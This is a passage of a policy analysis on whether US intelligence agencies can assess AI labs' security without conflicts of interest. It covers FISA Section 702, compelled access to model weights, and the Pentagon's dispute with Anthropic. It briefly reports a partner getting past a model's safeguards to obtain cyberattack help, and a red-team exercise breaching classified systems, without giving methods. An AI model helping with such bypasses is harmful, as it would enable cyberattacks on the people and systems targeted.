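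Supporters want to renew the programme through the annual defence bill before the new Congress begins. According to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, a Democratic majority would probably reform it. On 18 November it was still undecided whether the bill would include the renewal, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, contains no later news.

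The main dispute is whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. A warrant rule would help a lab's American staff but not its foreign staff abroad, since the rule would cover only US persons.

If Congress doesn't renew Section 702 by March, foreign staff would gain more protection. The government would generally need an individual court order to collect their messages from American providers, and would have to show probable cause that each target was a foreign power or its agent. Few machine-learning researchers would meet that standard. But the NSA could still intercept their messages abroad under Executive Order 12333. In June two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft a new executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

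The lapse of Title VII has already weakened one protection for Americans, Section 704, which required a court order to spy on US persons abroad. These orders last at most 90 days, so any issued before the lapse should have expired by about 10 September. For collection overseas, the remaining safeguard appears to be the Attorney General's finding under Executive Order 12333, which no judge has to approve.

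### Incidental collection

When the NSA lawfully targets a foreigner, it also collects what other people say to that person. If the target is a British researcher at an American lab, those people may include colleagues in San Francisco. The legal term for this is incidental collection. Three federal appeals courts have held that it needs no warrant, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog.

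A British researcher with no official contacts would be hard to justify as a target, but one who advises the British government on AI could plausibly have information about a foreign government, which is an approved category. The ban on reverse targeting depends on the agency's purpose, and an analyst with a valid reason to target the researcher could still be pleased to see the lab's internal email.

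Agencies can then search the stored messages for a US person's name, including a company's. The search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, and NSA lawyers must approve the terms analysts use to search message content. The NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center together reported 7,724 such terms in 2025, about twice as many as in 2023. The NSA also ran 8,328 searches of metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when.

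Some of these searches would help a lab. ODNI lists finding victims of foreign cyberattacks as one use, and a search for a lab's name might turn up Chinese hackers discussing its servers. An outsider couldn't tell that search from one by an analyst curious about the lab's plans. Agencies record their searches, but labs can't inspect the records.

### The compliance record

PCLOB staff reported that, by the government's own count, the NSA's rate of compliance with its targeting rules was at least 99.82% from 2021 to 2024. Applied to the 349,823 people and groups that the agencies targeted in 2025, a 99.82% rate would mean roughly 630 errors. This is a good record, but it doesn't show that the rules protect labs, because targeting a lab's foreign researcher for a valid reason counts as complying.

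The record on searches is less reassuring. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, sued to obtain a 2021 report by the NSA's inspector general. The report found that analysts had searched for Americans using terms the agency's lawyers hadn't approved, and that the NSA hadn't finished building a system to prevent this. POGO's *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules* describes two later incidents. One analyst looked up two people they had met through a dating service, and two others looked up a possible tenant for a property they owned.

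Those analysts acted out of personal curiosity, not to advance the agency's mission. Analysts could misuse a lab's staff list for the same reason. The latest public figures for the NSA cover June to November 2022, when improper searches rose 7.7%. POGO found no public count for more recent years.

The FBI publishes more than the NSA. The Justice Department reviews every search the bureau makes for a US person, and *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, puts the bureau's compliance at 98.9%. But the bureau receives data on only about 3% of Section 702 targets, so its improved compliance shows little about the NSA.

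### Who checks the agencies

PCLOB's members can read classified files that a lab's lawyers would never see. In January 2025, Trump removed its Democratic members, including Edward Felten, one of the outside experts who had reviewed NIST's work on Dual_EC_DRBG. That left one member, the Republican Beth Williams, on a board that needs three for a quorum. The Record reported that without a quorum, the board couldn't open new projects or close old ones.

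A judge ruled in May 2025 that firing Felten and his colleague Travis LeBlanc was illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The case was still in dispute in November 2026, when the Brennan Center published *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026).

The April 2026 compliance report therefore came from the board's staff, without a vote by a full board. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes a critic who called it "a BethCLOB report". PCLOB's *Events and Press* records that Williams had also written an article urging Congress to renew the programme. The compliance percentages come from reviews by the Justice Department and ODNI, so they don't depend on her opinion, but the report lacks the board's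 independent judgment of what they mean.

The surveillance court still functions, and the agencies must tell both the court and Congress about every violation they identify. But the public sees the court's opinions late. The March 2026 order that keeps Section 702 running was still secret in early December.

### An American lab with a London office

Suppose a lab incorporated in Delaware has its headquarters in San Francisco and a British subsidiary in London. The table shows what the NSA would need before it could secretly target each part, except in emergencies.

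| Target | US person? | What the NSA would need in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Delaware company | Yes | A court order, with probable cause that the company is an agent of a foreign power |
| The British subsidiary | No | A foreign intelligence purpose |
| An American researcher in San Francisco | Yes | A court order, with probable cause |
| A Chinese researcher on a work visa in San Francisco | No | A court order, with probable cause |
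| The same Chinese researcher, visiting Beijing | No | A foreign intelligence purpose |
| A British researcher in London | No | A foreign intelligence purpose |
| An American researcher in London | Yes | Probable cause, but possibly only the Attorney General's approval |
| A foreign company using the lab's chatbot | No | A foreign intelligence purpose |

FISA court orders against Americans are rare. In 2025 the government used the law's probable-cause powers on an estimated 606 targets, of whom 49 were US persons. An American lab without foreign government backing is unlikely to be targeted this way.

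The agency can't use Section 702 to target the Chinese researcher while she is in the United States. When she flies home, it can target her if it expects her to have foreign intelligence. The testers would know who she is from the staff list the lab gave them, and they might learn her travel dates from her bookings.

Foreigners abroad have some protection. Executive Order 14086, from 2022, requires American signals intelligence to be necessary and proportionate, whatever the target's nationality. It also bars the agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, though they may collect them for national security. A British researcher can complain through the British authorities and have the case reviewed in the United States. But he won't learn from the reply whether anyone spied on him, and a president could revoke the order. LeBlanc told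 Just Security that European officials had relied heavily on the board's independent reports when judging whether the safeguards were adequate.

### Which conflicts the limits reduce

The limits do most to reduce the risk that an agency collects intelligence on the lab's staff, at least for Americans and anyone else working in the United States. They make it hard for the NSA to read an employee's email after seeing their staff file. They don't stop it from building files on staff abroad, and agencies can buy some personal data on Americans from commercial brokers without a warrant.

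The limits also clearly make it a crime for an agency to secretly steal the weights without a court order, as long as the weights belong to the American company and sit on servers in the United States. If a British subsidiary keeps its own copy in London, that protection largely disappears. So a lab with foreign subsidiaries has a legal reason, as well as a security one, to keep ownership of the weights in the American company and store no copies abroad. The limits apply to secret collection, so they don't prevent the government from asking for the weights or buying access to the model.

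An agency that plants a weakness in a lab's systems hasn't yet collected anything, so the collection rules apply only indirectly. They would forbid using the weakness to spy on the American company but not using it to read the messages of the lab's foreign customers, the agency's most likely targets.

The limits do not stop an agency from keeping secret a zero-day in software that both the lab and a foreign ministry use. Breaking into the ministry is ordinary foreign intelligence work, and a description of the flaw contains no information about Americans. The limits also do not stop an assessor from judging a supplier too harshly or too leniently, since a biased assessment requires no spying.

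A lab could extend some of this protection to its foreign employees and customers by contract. Its testing agreement could require the NSA to use its existing US-person procedures when handling information from the test about any of the lab's employees, in any country, or any customers whose data the testers see. The NSA might still refuse to cover foreign customers, which would give the lab some evidence that the agency wanted access partly to collect intelligence on them.

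## Can a government compel access to weights or a backdoor?

Surveillance law limits what an agency can secretly collect, but it doesn't stop a government from ordering a company to hand something over. A lab might therefore fear that a security assessment is the first step towards such an order. A government could demand use of the lab's model, a copy of its weights, changes to how it behaves, or a hidden way into the lab's systems. American law gives the president fairly strong powers to demand use of a model, but much weaker ones to demand the weights or a retrained model. British and Australian laws come closer to allowing an order for a hidden way in.

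### Using the model

The Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Its most routine power requires companies to fill government orders first. Under it, a lab would have to serve the Pentagon before other customers, but with the same product. The Act also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and allocate goods and services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes these broader powers as largely untested.

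On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its restrictions were part of the product and that it sold nobody a version without them, while the Pentagon could have argued that it wanted the same model on different terms. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favours the government. No court had to decide because, according to Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped the threat that Friday and chose the supply-chain-risk label instead.

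According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise get enough without real hardship in the civilian market. This test suits aluminium better than software, since a model can serve another customer as long as there are enough chips to run it. A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 would also confine these powers to declared emergencies.

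The Act may not last. The stopgap funding law that extended the information-sharing law also extended the DPA, but only until 11 December 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*. A threat to use the DPA can still work even if no court ever upholds that use. Refusing a formal DPA order can be a crime, so a lab would probably have to obey under protest while it asked a judge to block the order.

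### Copying the weights

A government with its own copy of the weights would no longer depend on the lab. The original Defense Production Act let the president requisition private property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

Under the powers that remain, the government would have to argue that the weights are something the lab supplies. The leading American labs don't normally sell copies of their best models' weights, so the lab would have a better case for refusing than Anthropic had in February. That case would be weaker if the lab had already put a copy on government machines. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to run one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and a government lawyer could cite such an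 arrangement as evidence that the company supplies weights.

If the government took the weights anyway, the lab could claim compensation, since the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in the *Monsanto* case. But compensation wouldn't make the government return its copy.

Two other American powers apply to weights, but neither has given the government a copy. In 2023, President Biden used the DPA's information-gathering provisions to make labs report on their training runs, test results and weights, but not to make them hand over the weights themselves. Export controls cover weights more naturally than they cover anything else a lab has, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. They would let the Commerce Department stop a lab from sending weights abroad or showing them to foreign staff, but they don't entitle the government to a copy.

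The European Union has the clearest published power to inspect a model. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers and evaluate their models, and it can use outside experts to do so. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the American executive order, whose threshold for early access is classified. Even the European power is for evaluating a model, so it would be a poor basis for keeping a copy to use in intelligence work.

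No state is publicly known to have ordered a frontier lab to hand over its weights. The closest case is Hegseth's reported demand in February for a signed document giving the military "full access" to Anthropic's model, described at the time by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The dispute was about limits on use, so he probably didn't mean the weights. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because a government could classify such a demand. China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work, and a Chinese lab that received a demand for weights would be unlikely to announce it.

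### Changing the model

Ordering a lab to retrain its model would be a bigger step than making it drop a contract term. A model retrained to remove its safeguards looks like a new product, and the DPA doesn't clearly let the government compel a company to make one. The government could argue that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein doubts that courts would accept this, partly because the Supreme Court has become sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague laws.

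The lab could also argue that its training decisions are speech, so forcing it to train the model differently would violate the First Amendment. The courts haven't settled this. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) calls it unclear whether weights count as speech at all, but still recommends that any licensing system for them include free-speech protections.

A government may also want *stronger* safeguards, as it did in June 2026, when it got its way through export controls.

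### A hidden way in

An agency can weaken a product covertly, as the NSA very probably did with Dual_EC_DRBG, but a government can also try to order a company to weaken its own product. The best-known American attempt came in 2016, after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had an iPhone used by one of the killers, and feared it would erase its data after ten wrong passcode guesses. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that removed this limit. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to carry out their other decisions. Apple refused, saying the software would put other customers' phones at risk. The FBI dropped the case that March after a third party found a way into the phone.

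In a similar case in New York, another magistrate judge turned the government down, concluding that it was asking the court for "authority that Congress chose not to confer". Neither case set a binding precedent, but they make the All Writs Act a poor tool against a lab. The Act also works only in support of another court proceeding, such as a criminal search warrant, and the NSA doesn't conduct criminal investigations.

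Section 702 gives the NSA a more direct power over companies that handle communications. In 2024, Congress extended it to any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. The change followed a secret court ruling that one company, which the New York Times reported ran a data centre, didn't have to help. Critics fear the new definition could expand surveillance dramatically, according to CyberScoop. The Justice Department promised to apply the definition only to the type of company in the court case, but a later administration could drop the promise.

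The wider 2024 definition almost certainly covers data centres. It probably covers labs too, since they store their customers' conversations, and many may have been covered before the change. A company that defies a valid directive faces fines of at least $250,000 a day, according to the Brennan Center. It can challenge the directive in the surveillance court, but Yahoo lost a similar case in 2008, even though the law behind its directive had expired. The Congressional Research Service says the court can likewise enforce directives issued before the June 2026 lapse. It is less clear whether the agencies could serve a first directive on a lab now. A 2026 Senate bill would repeal the wider definition.

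None of this entitles the NSA to the weights, because they aren't anybody's communications. But the law requires companies to give whatever help the collection needs, and nobody outside the government knows how much re-engineering that help could include.

Britain's law is more explicit. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help carry out warrants. The notice can require the company to remove encryption it applied itself. A senior judge has to approve the notice, the minister has to consider whether it is technically feasible and what it would cost, and the company can't reveal that it exists.

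In January 2025 the Home Office reportedly used this power to demand access to iCloud backups that Apple had encrypted so that even it couldn't read them. The demand covered users worldwide. The next month Apple withdrew the encryption feature from Britain. It also took the government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which refused to keep the existence of the case secret. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. By October the Financial Times had reported a new notice, limited to British users, and a hearing was due in early 2026.

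A chatbot could well fall within the British Act's broad definition of a telecommunications service, so a lab with British customers might receive a notice about their conversations. The Act would also be poorly suited to obtaining weights, since they aren't customers' data. The Apple case suggests that a large foreign company can resist a notice by withdrawing a feature, but that its users may end up less secure anyway. Apple also had help from the American government, which a lab that had fallen out with Washington might not get.

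Australia's 2018 assistance law covers almost any company with an online service that Australians use. Police and the domestic security service can order a company to use capabilities it already has, and the attorney-general can order it to build new ones. The Australian Signals Directorate, the agency most like the NSA, can only ask for voluntary help. The law also forbids any order that would make a company build a "systemic weakness" into its product or stop it from fixing one. This ban has a large gap, because a weakness aimed at one person's device doesn't count as systemic. Still, no American statute appears to protect a lab as clearly from an order to leave a vulnerability unfixed.

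### The June 2026 export order

The American government's most forceful move against a lab so far, the 12 June letter that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, used none of these powers. It was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company as soon as it arrives, without public rulemaking. Commerce had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

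The two sides disagreed about what had prompted the letter. David Sacks said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain help with cyberattacks. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic said the method was narrow and turned up only minor flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The Council on Foreign Relations reports another theory, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission.

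The legal basis was shaky. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. Commerce had also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that members thought Commerce lacked it. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the order ended so quickly that no court appears to have ruled on whether it was lawful.

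Commerce eased the order on 26 June, letting selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June and that customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July. The government had gained a say in how Anthropic released its models by using its power to stop exports.

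### Whether the framework is voluntary

The sentence in Executive Order 14409 that rules out mandatory licensing begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize", so it limits only how officials may read Section 3. It doesn't restrict Commerce's powers under export law, so the June letter could contradict the spirit of the order without violating its text.

Adam Conner argues in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is now voluntary "in name only". His best evidence is the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced that at the government's request it would release the model only to a small group of partners whose names the government had seen. The wider launch waited for the administration's approval, which Axios reported on 8 July. Conner accepts that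 the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects to the secrecy and the lack of any law behind it.

The administration disputes this description, and a White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). OpenAI called its restriction a short-term step. No published rule penalises a lab for staying out of the framework, and the June letter responded to a particular flaw, not to a refusal to take part.

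Conner is probably right about how the system works in practice for the largest labs. Even without a formal licence rule, a company understands that officials can switch off its best product on a Friday evening. However, three models from two companies in one summer are a small sample, and outsiders can't compare these cases with the framework's actual terms. A lab considering a security test under Section 4(c) has less freedom to refuse than the word "willing" in the memorandum suggests.

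### What an assessment adds

A security assessment does not give an agency new legal powers, but it can make existing ones easier to use. A lab has plenty of room to contest a vague demand for "the model". An agency that has tested the lab can name the file, the servers that hold it and the employees who can authorise a copy. A judge can enforce such a specific order much more easily.

An assessor can also learn that an unreleased model exists. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, estimates that in early 2026 the labs' unreleased models were about two months ahead of the public ones. It argues that neither the executive order nor the export letter covered them properly. It proposes requiring the top companies to give agencies such as the NSA access to a model as soon as it becomes the best they have. Testers who had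 mapped a lab's storage would already know which unreleased models to ask for. A lab could partly prevent this by giving its models meaningless file names and keeping testers away from the models' performance results.

Assessors could also answer the lab's technical objections to an order. Apple told the court in 2016 that the FBI's order was too burdensome, and British ministers must consider feasibility before they issue a notice. In June Anthropic said it couldn't block only its foreign users at short notice. An agency that had just examined the company's access controls would have known whether that was true. That knowledge could have helped Anthropic, because a better-informed order might have let American customers keep using the models.

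But keeping the agencies out, for example by turning down an NSA security test, wouldn't protect a lab from an order. The DPA applies to companies that have never worked with the government, and officials can use its information-gathering powers to make a lab answer questions. The export letter didn't depend on any inspection of Anthropic's network. It was reportedly prompted by a model test that one of Anthropic's own investors apparently ran using a product already on sale.

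A lab could ask the agency to promise not to use test findings to prepare a compulsory order, or share them with anyone who might. A promise from the NSA alone would be useful, but it wouldn't cover the officials most likely to act, because Commerce issues export letters and the president can delegate DPA powers to several departments.

Apple could limit what governments could demand by designing its backups so that it held no key. A lab can similarly limit what governments can demand about its customers by deleting their conversations quickly. It can't delete the weights, because it needs them to run the model.

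## Can an agency assess a company whose models it uses?

Governments can usually buy access to a lab's model like any other customer, so they rarely need to compel the lab to hand it over. Buying access creates a conflict of interest when the customer, or another part of the same department, also tests the lab's security. In 2026 the Pentagon called Anthropic a danger to national security while the NSA, part of the Pentagon, was adopting the company's newest model.

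### How buying distorts a test

Suppose the NSA's analysts use a lab's model every day, and the agency's testers then find that a contractor's account can copy the weights. If the report called the lab insecure, other officials might suspend use of the model. The analysts' managers would therefore want milder wording, or want the testers to skip any system whose repair would interrupt the service. If the testers still gave the lab a full list of its weaknesses, the leniency would mostly harm outsiders who rely on the report's verdict, such as Congress or other agencies that buy from the lab.

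A customer also cares more about some weaknesses than others. An intruder who tampered with the model would harm the agency's own work, but one who only copied the weights would leave the agency's model working as before. The NSA's defensive staff would still worry about theft, but the officials who manage its contracts may give it little thought.

A customer in a dispute with the lab has the opposite temptation, and it wouldn't need to invent faults. RAND judged in 2024 that labs could not yet reach its highest security level, so an honest tester could probably find serious faults at any of them. An official who wanted leverage over one lab could act on that lab's faults and ignore similar ones at its competitors.

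The lab has reason to please an assessor that is also a customer. It might accept a recommended product without asking why, or let testers into systems they don't need to see. It might also hide its worst problems, because the people reading the report could influence the next contract. Government favour matters to private customers too. Nick Patience, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that the newest agreements with CAISI were a form of political insurance for corporate buyers. He saw a "massive contagion risk" in choosing an AI supplier that lacked the government's favour, especially for a business that wants federal contracts.

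### The Pentagon's label

Anthropic had been a well-regarded supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

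That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and made no complaint about its security, but gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, but also to use the Defense Production Act, which treated it as essential to national security.

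Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label on social media. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract with Amodei since December, wrote the justification afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He said that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation, and that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

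The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence before the department applies this label. In this case, the government's whole rationale came from the official who was trying to close the deal. The department later conceded that it had made procedural errors.

The technical claim did not hold up either. Once Anthropic delivers a model for use on Pentagon systems, it can't see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and argued instead that it couldn't trust the company.

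The label hurt Anthropic's business before a judge blocked it. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the label, and Anthropic said it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the restrictions stood.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In its brief to the appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) explains that one designation rests on a defence procurement statute and the other on a law about federal supply chains.

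Judge Rita Lin in California, who heard the case about the defence statute, temporarily blocked that designation on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a hearing and misapplied the statute. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

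The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in military purchasing during a war, MeriTalk reported. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed under the contract.

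On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not publicly decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

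Katsas may be right that a department at war can reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier that sets its own limits, but that is a good reason to buy from somebody else. Lin's account of the motive is more convincing, because the same restrictions had been in place throughout the vetting and nobody in the government had recorded a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The dispute was also never about whether foreign spies could get into Anthropic's network, so the label was not a judgment on the company's defences. It shows how a department with a grievance can use security language, and a lab should expect that language to be more persuasive if a real test report supports it.

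### The NSA kept using the models

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, a month after the supply chain risk label. *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation* (Curry, 2026) relays an Axios report that the NSA was among about 40 organisations with access and was scanning its own systems for flaws. The organisations got the model through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Judge Lin counted the government's interest in Mythos as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. Anthropic had also committed substantial resources to helping the government secure critical software, at no charge to national security customers.

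The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt Mythos and support its use. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relays this and says the agency was using the model for offensive operations. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* covers the same report but says only that the agency had begun exploring such use. Neither account establishes that the engineers took part in live operations.

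If a lab's engineers worked inside the NSA, they would complicate the agency's test of that lab. A tester could casually ask one of them how the lab stores its weights and learn something the lab's lawyers had kept out of the testing agreement. The engineers would also have built something the agency valued, which would give both the agency and the lab a reason to avoid an unpleasant report. But the testers would have someone to call when they found an urgent problem.

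When the June export-control order cut parts of the NSA off from Mythos 5, the agency may have kept earlier versions, Defense One reported. But its red teams reportedly lost access to Mythos because their permission had come through Project Glasswing. Senator Mark Warner, citing the NSA's director, had said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official said that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was part of a red-team exercise. Even by the official's account, the NSA's testers were using a lab's product to do their job.

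That could become awkward if the same testers assessed labs. A team that used Anthropic's model to attack OpenAI's network would reveal OpenAI's weaknesses to Anthropic, unless it ran the model somewhere Anthropic couldn't see the prompts. If the team tested Anthropic itself, it would be judging the supplier of its best tool.

Defense One reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 became available to federal customers in August. That same month, Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, asked for access to all the models. Using several suppliers gives the NSA less reason to be lenient with any one of them. But if the agency gets the access Kosiba wants, every American lab it might assess will be one of its suppliers.

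An NSA team that assessed Anthropic that summer would have faced conflicting pressures. The agency could have lost its access to Mythos after a harsh report, while a favourable one would have weakened the Pentagon's position in court.

### What NSPM-11 asks for

NSPM-11, the June memorandum, makes the national security agencies both buyers and protectors of the labs' models. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a growing view in the White House that the agencies had been too slow to adopt frontier models. The table shows the relevant clauses from the White House text side by side.

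| Section | What it asks for | Possible effect on a security test |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a), adoption | Agencies should make the best models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay" | A bad report could delay a rollout, so officials may want a lenient one |
| 2(c), vendor control | No company may be able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the armed forces depend on | Testers may treat a lab's own safeguards as faults |
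| 4(c), protection | The NSA and others should form partnerships to "help secure America's most cutting-edge AI technologies" | Testers should report everything that helps a thief |

The second and third clauses can conflict over a security control. Suppose a lab installs a model in a government data centre and encrypts the weights so that they load only after a check with the lab's own server. A thief who copied the file couldn't run it, but the lab could also switch the model off by refusing the check. A tester working under Section 4(c) should praise a design that a buyer working under Section 2(c) has to get rid of. If the same agency does both jobs, the lab can't tell whether advice to remove the check comes from the tester or the buyer.

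Both sides could accept some compromises. For example, the government could hold a second key in a sealed device, so that the model would start without the lab's approval but a copied file would still be useless elsewhere. The lab could suggest this only if it knew that the agency's request was about control, not security.

The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include testing arrangements, threat-intelligence sharing and operational needs. They must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. These exceptions give agencies another source of leverage over suppliers. A lab that depended on one would have to satisfy the department again every year, and would find it hard to refuse if the NSA's testers asked for something outside their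 agreement.

### Separating the buyer from the tester

The NSA already runs a scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), in which private laboratories test commercial security products that the government wants to use in national security systems. NIAP publishes a list of requirements for each type of product, such as a firewall, and the product's maker pays a licensed laboratory to test it against that list. NIAP staff check the laboratory's work and add products that pass to a public list. Agencies running national security systems generally have to buy from that list.

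The requirements are set before any company applies and are the same for every company. An official with a grievance would find it hard to fail one firewall for something that the testing laboratories had accepted in another. An official who badly wanted a product would also find it hard to approve one that fell short, because the laboratory would have to sign a report saying that it met each requirement.

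But the NSA still writes or approves the requirements and makes the final decision. It could leave a weakness off the list so that no maker's product is checked for it, as it may have wanted to do with Dual_EC_DRBG. The maker also chooses and pays the laboratory, so a strict laboratory may lose business. And a laboratory can miss serious faults, as the one that certified Juniper's software did.

In a version for labs, the NSA could use what it knows about foreign intelligence services to write the requirements for guarding weights, and private firms would test each lab against them. The agency would see a short verdict, but not the lab's network map or staff files. The requirements would be public, so anyone could notice one that served the government as a buyer, such as a ban on remote shut-off. But they would have to leave out the agency's most secret knowledge, since publishing a requirement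 can reveal which attack prompted it. NIAP also tests finished products, which don't change during testing, while a lab's staff and network change every week.

Under CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, CAISI evaluates models and GSA handles the purchasing. Both are civilian bodies and neither collects intelligence, so the arrangement avoids most of the conflicts of interest that arise with the NSA.

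Independent testing can give a lab evidence to use in court, but it cannot make a customer keep buying and would not necessarily protect the lab from a political decision. On 27 February, the day of Trump's announcement, GSA told agencies that its AI platform would immediately suspend all of Anthropic's models, even though Anthropic had worked with CAISI since 2024. Other agencies followed within days. Judge Lin found that the record contained no security finding to justify this, only the president's instruction and the Pentagon's thin memo.

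### Whether conflict rules bind the agency

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs US government purchasing, has rules on "organisational conflicts of interest". These cover contractors whose other business could bias their advice to the government, let them write the terms of a competition they hope to win, or give them inside information that their rivals lack. Officials must look for such conflicts before awarding a contract and avoid or reduce any they find, though a senior official can waive the rules.

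If the NSA hired a private firm to test Anthropic, and that firm also resold a competitor's models, the agency would have to deal with the conflict of interest. Federally funded research centres, which some people want as outside assessors, must also be free of such conflicts. But these conflict-of-interest rules don't apply to the agency itself, so they don't stop the NSA from testing a company whose product it uses, or a Pentagon negotiator from writing a risk assessment of the company they are negotiating with.

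Competitions between a government team and private bidders are a partial exception. In 2001 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, upheld a complaint against the Navy because the same people had helped write both the terms of such a competition and the Navy's own bid. The office applied the contractor rules by analogy. A security assessment isn't a competition for a contract, so a lab would struggle to use this precedent.

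Criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. An NSA tester who owned shares in a lab could not help assess it, but a tester whose office relied on the lab's model could, because the office's interest isn't a personal financial one.

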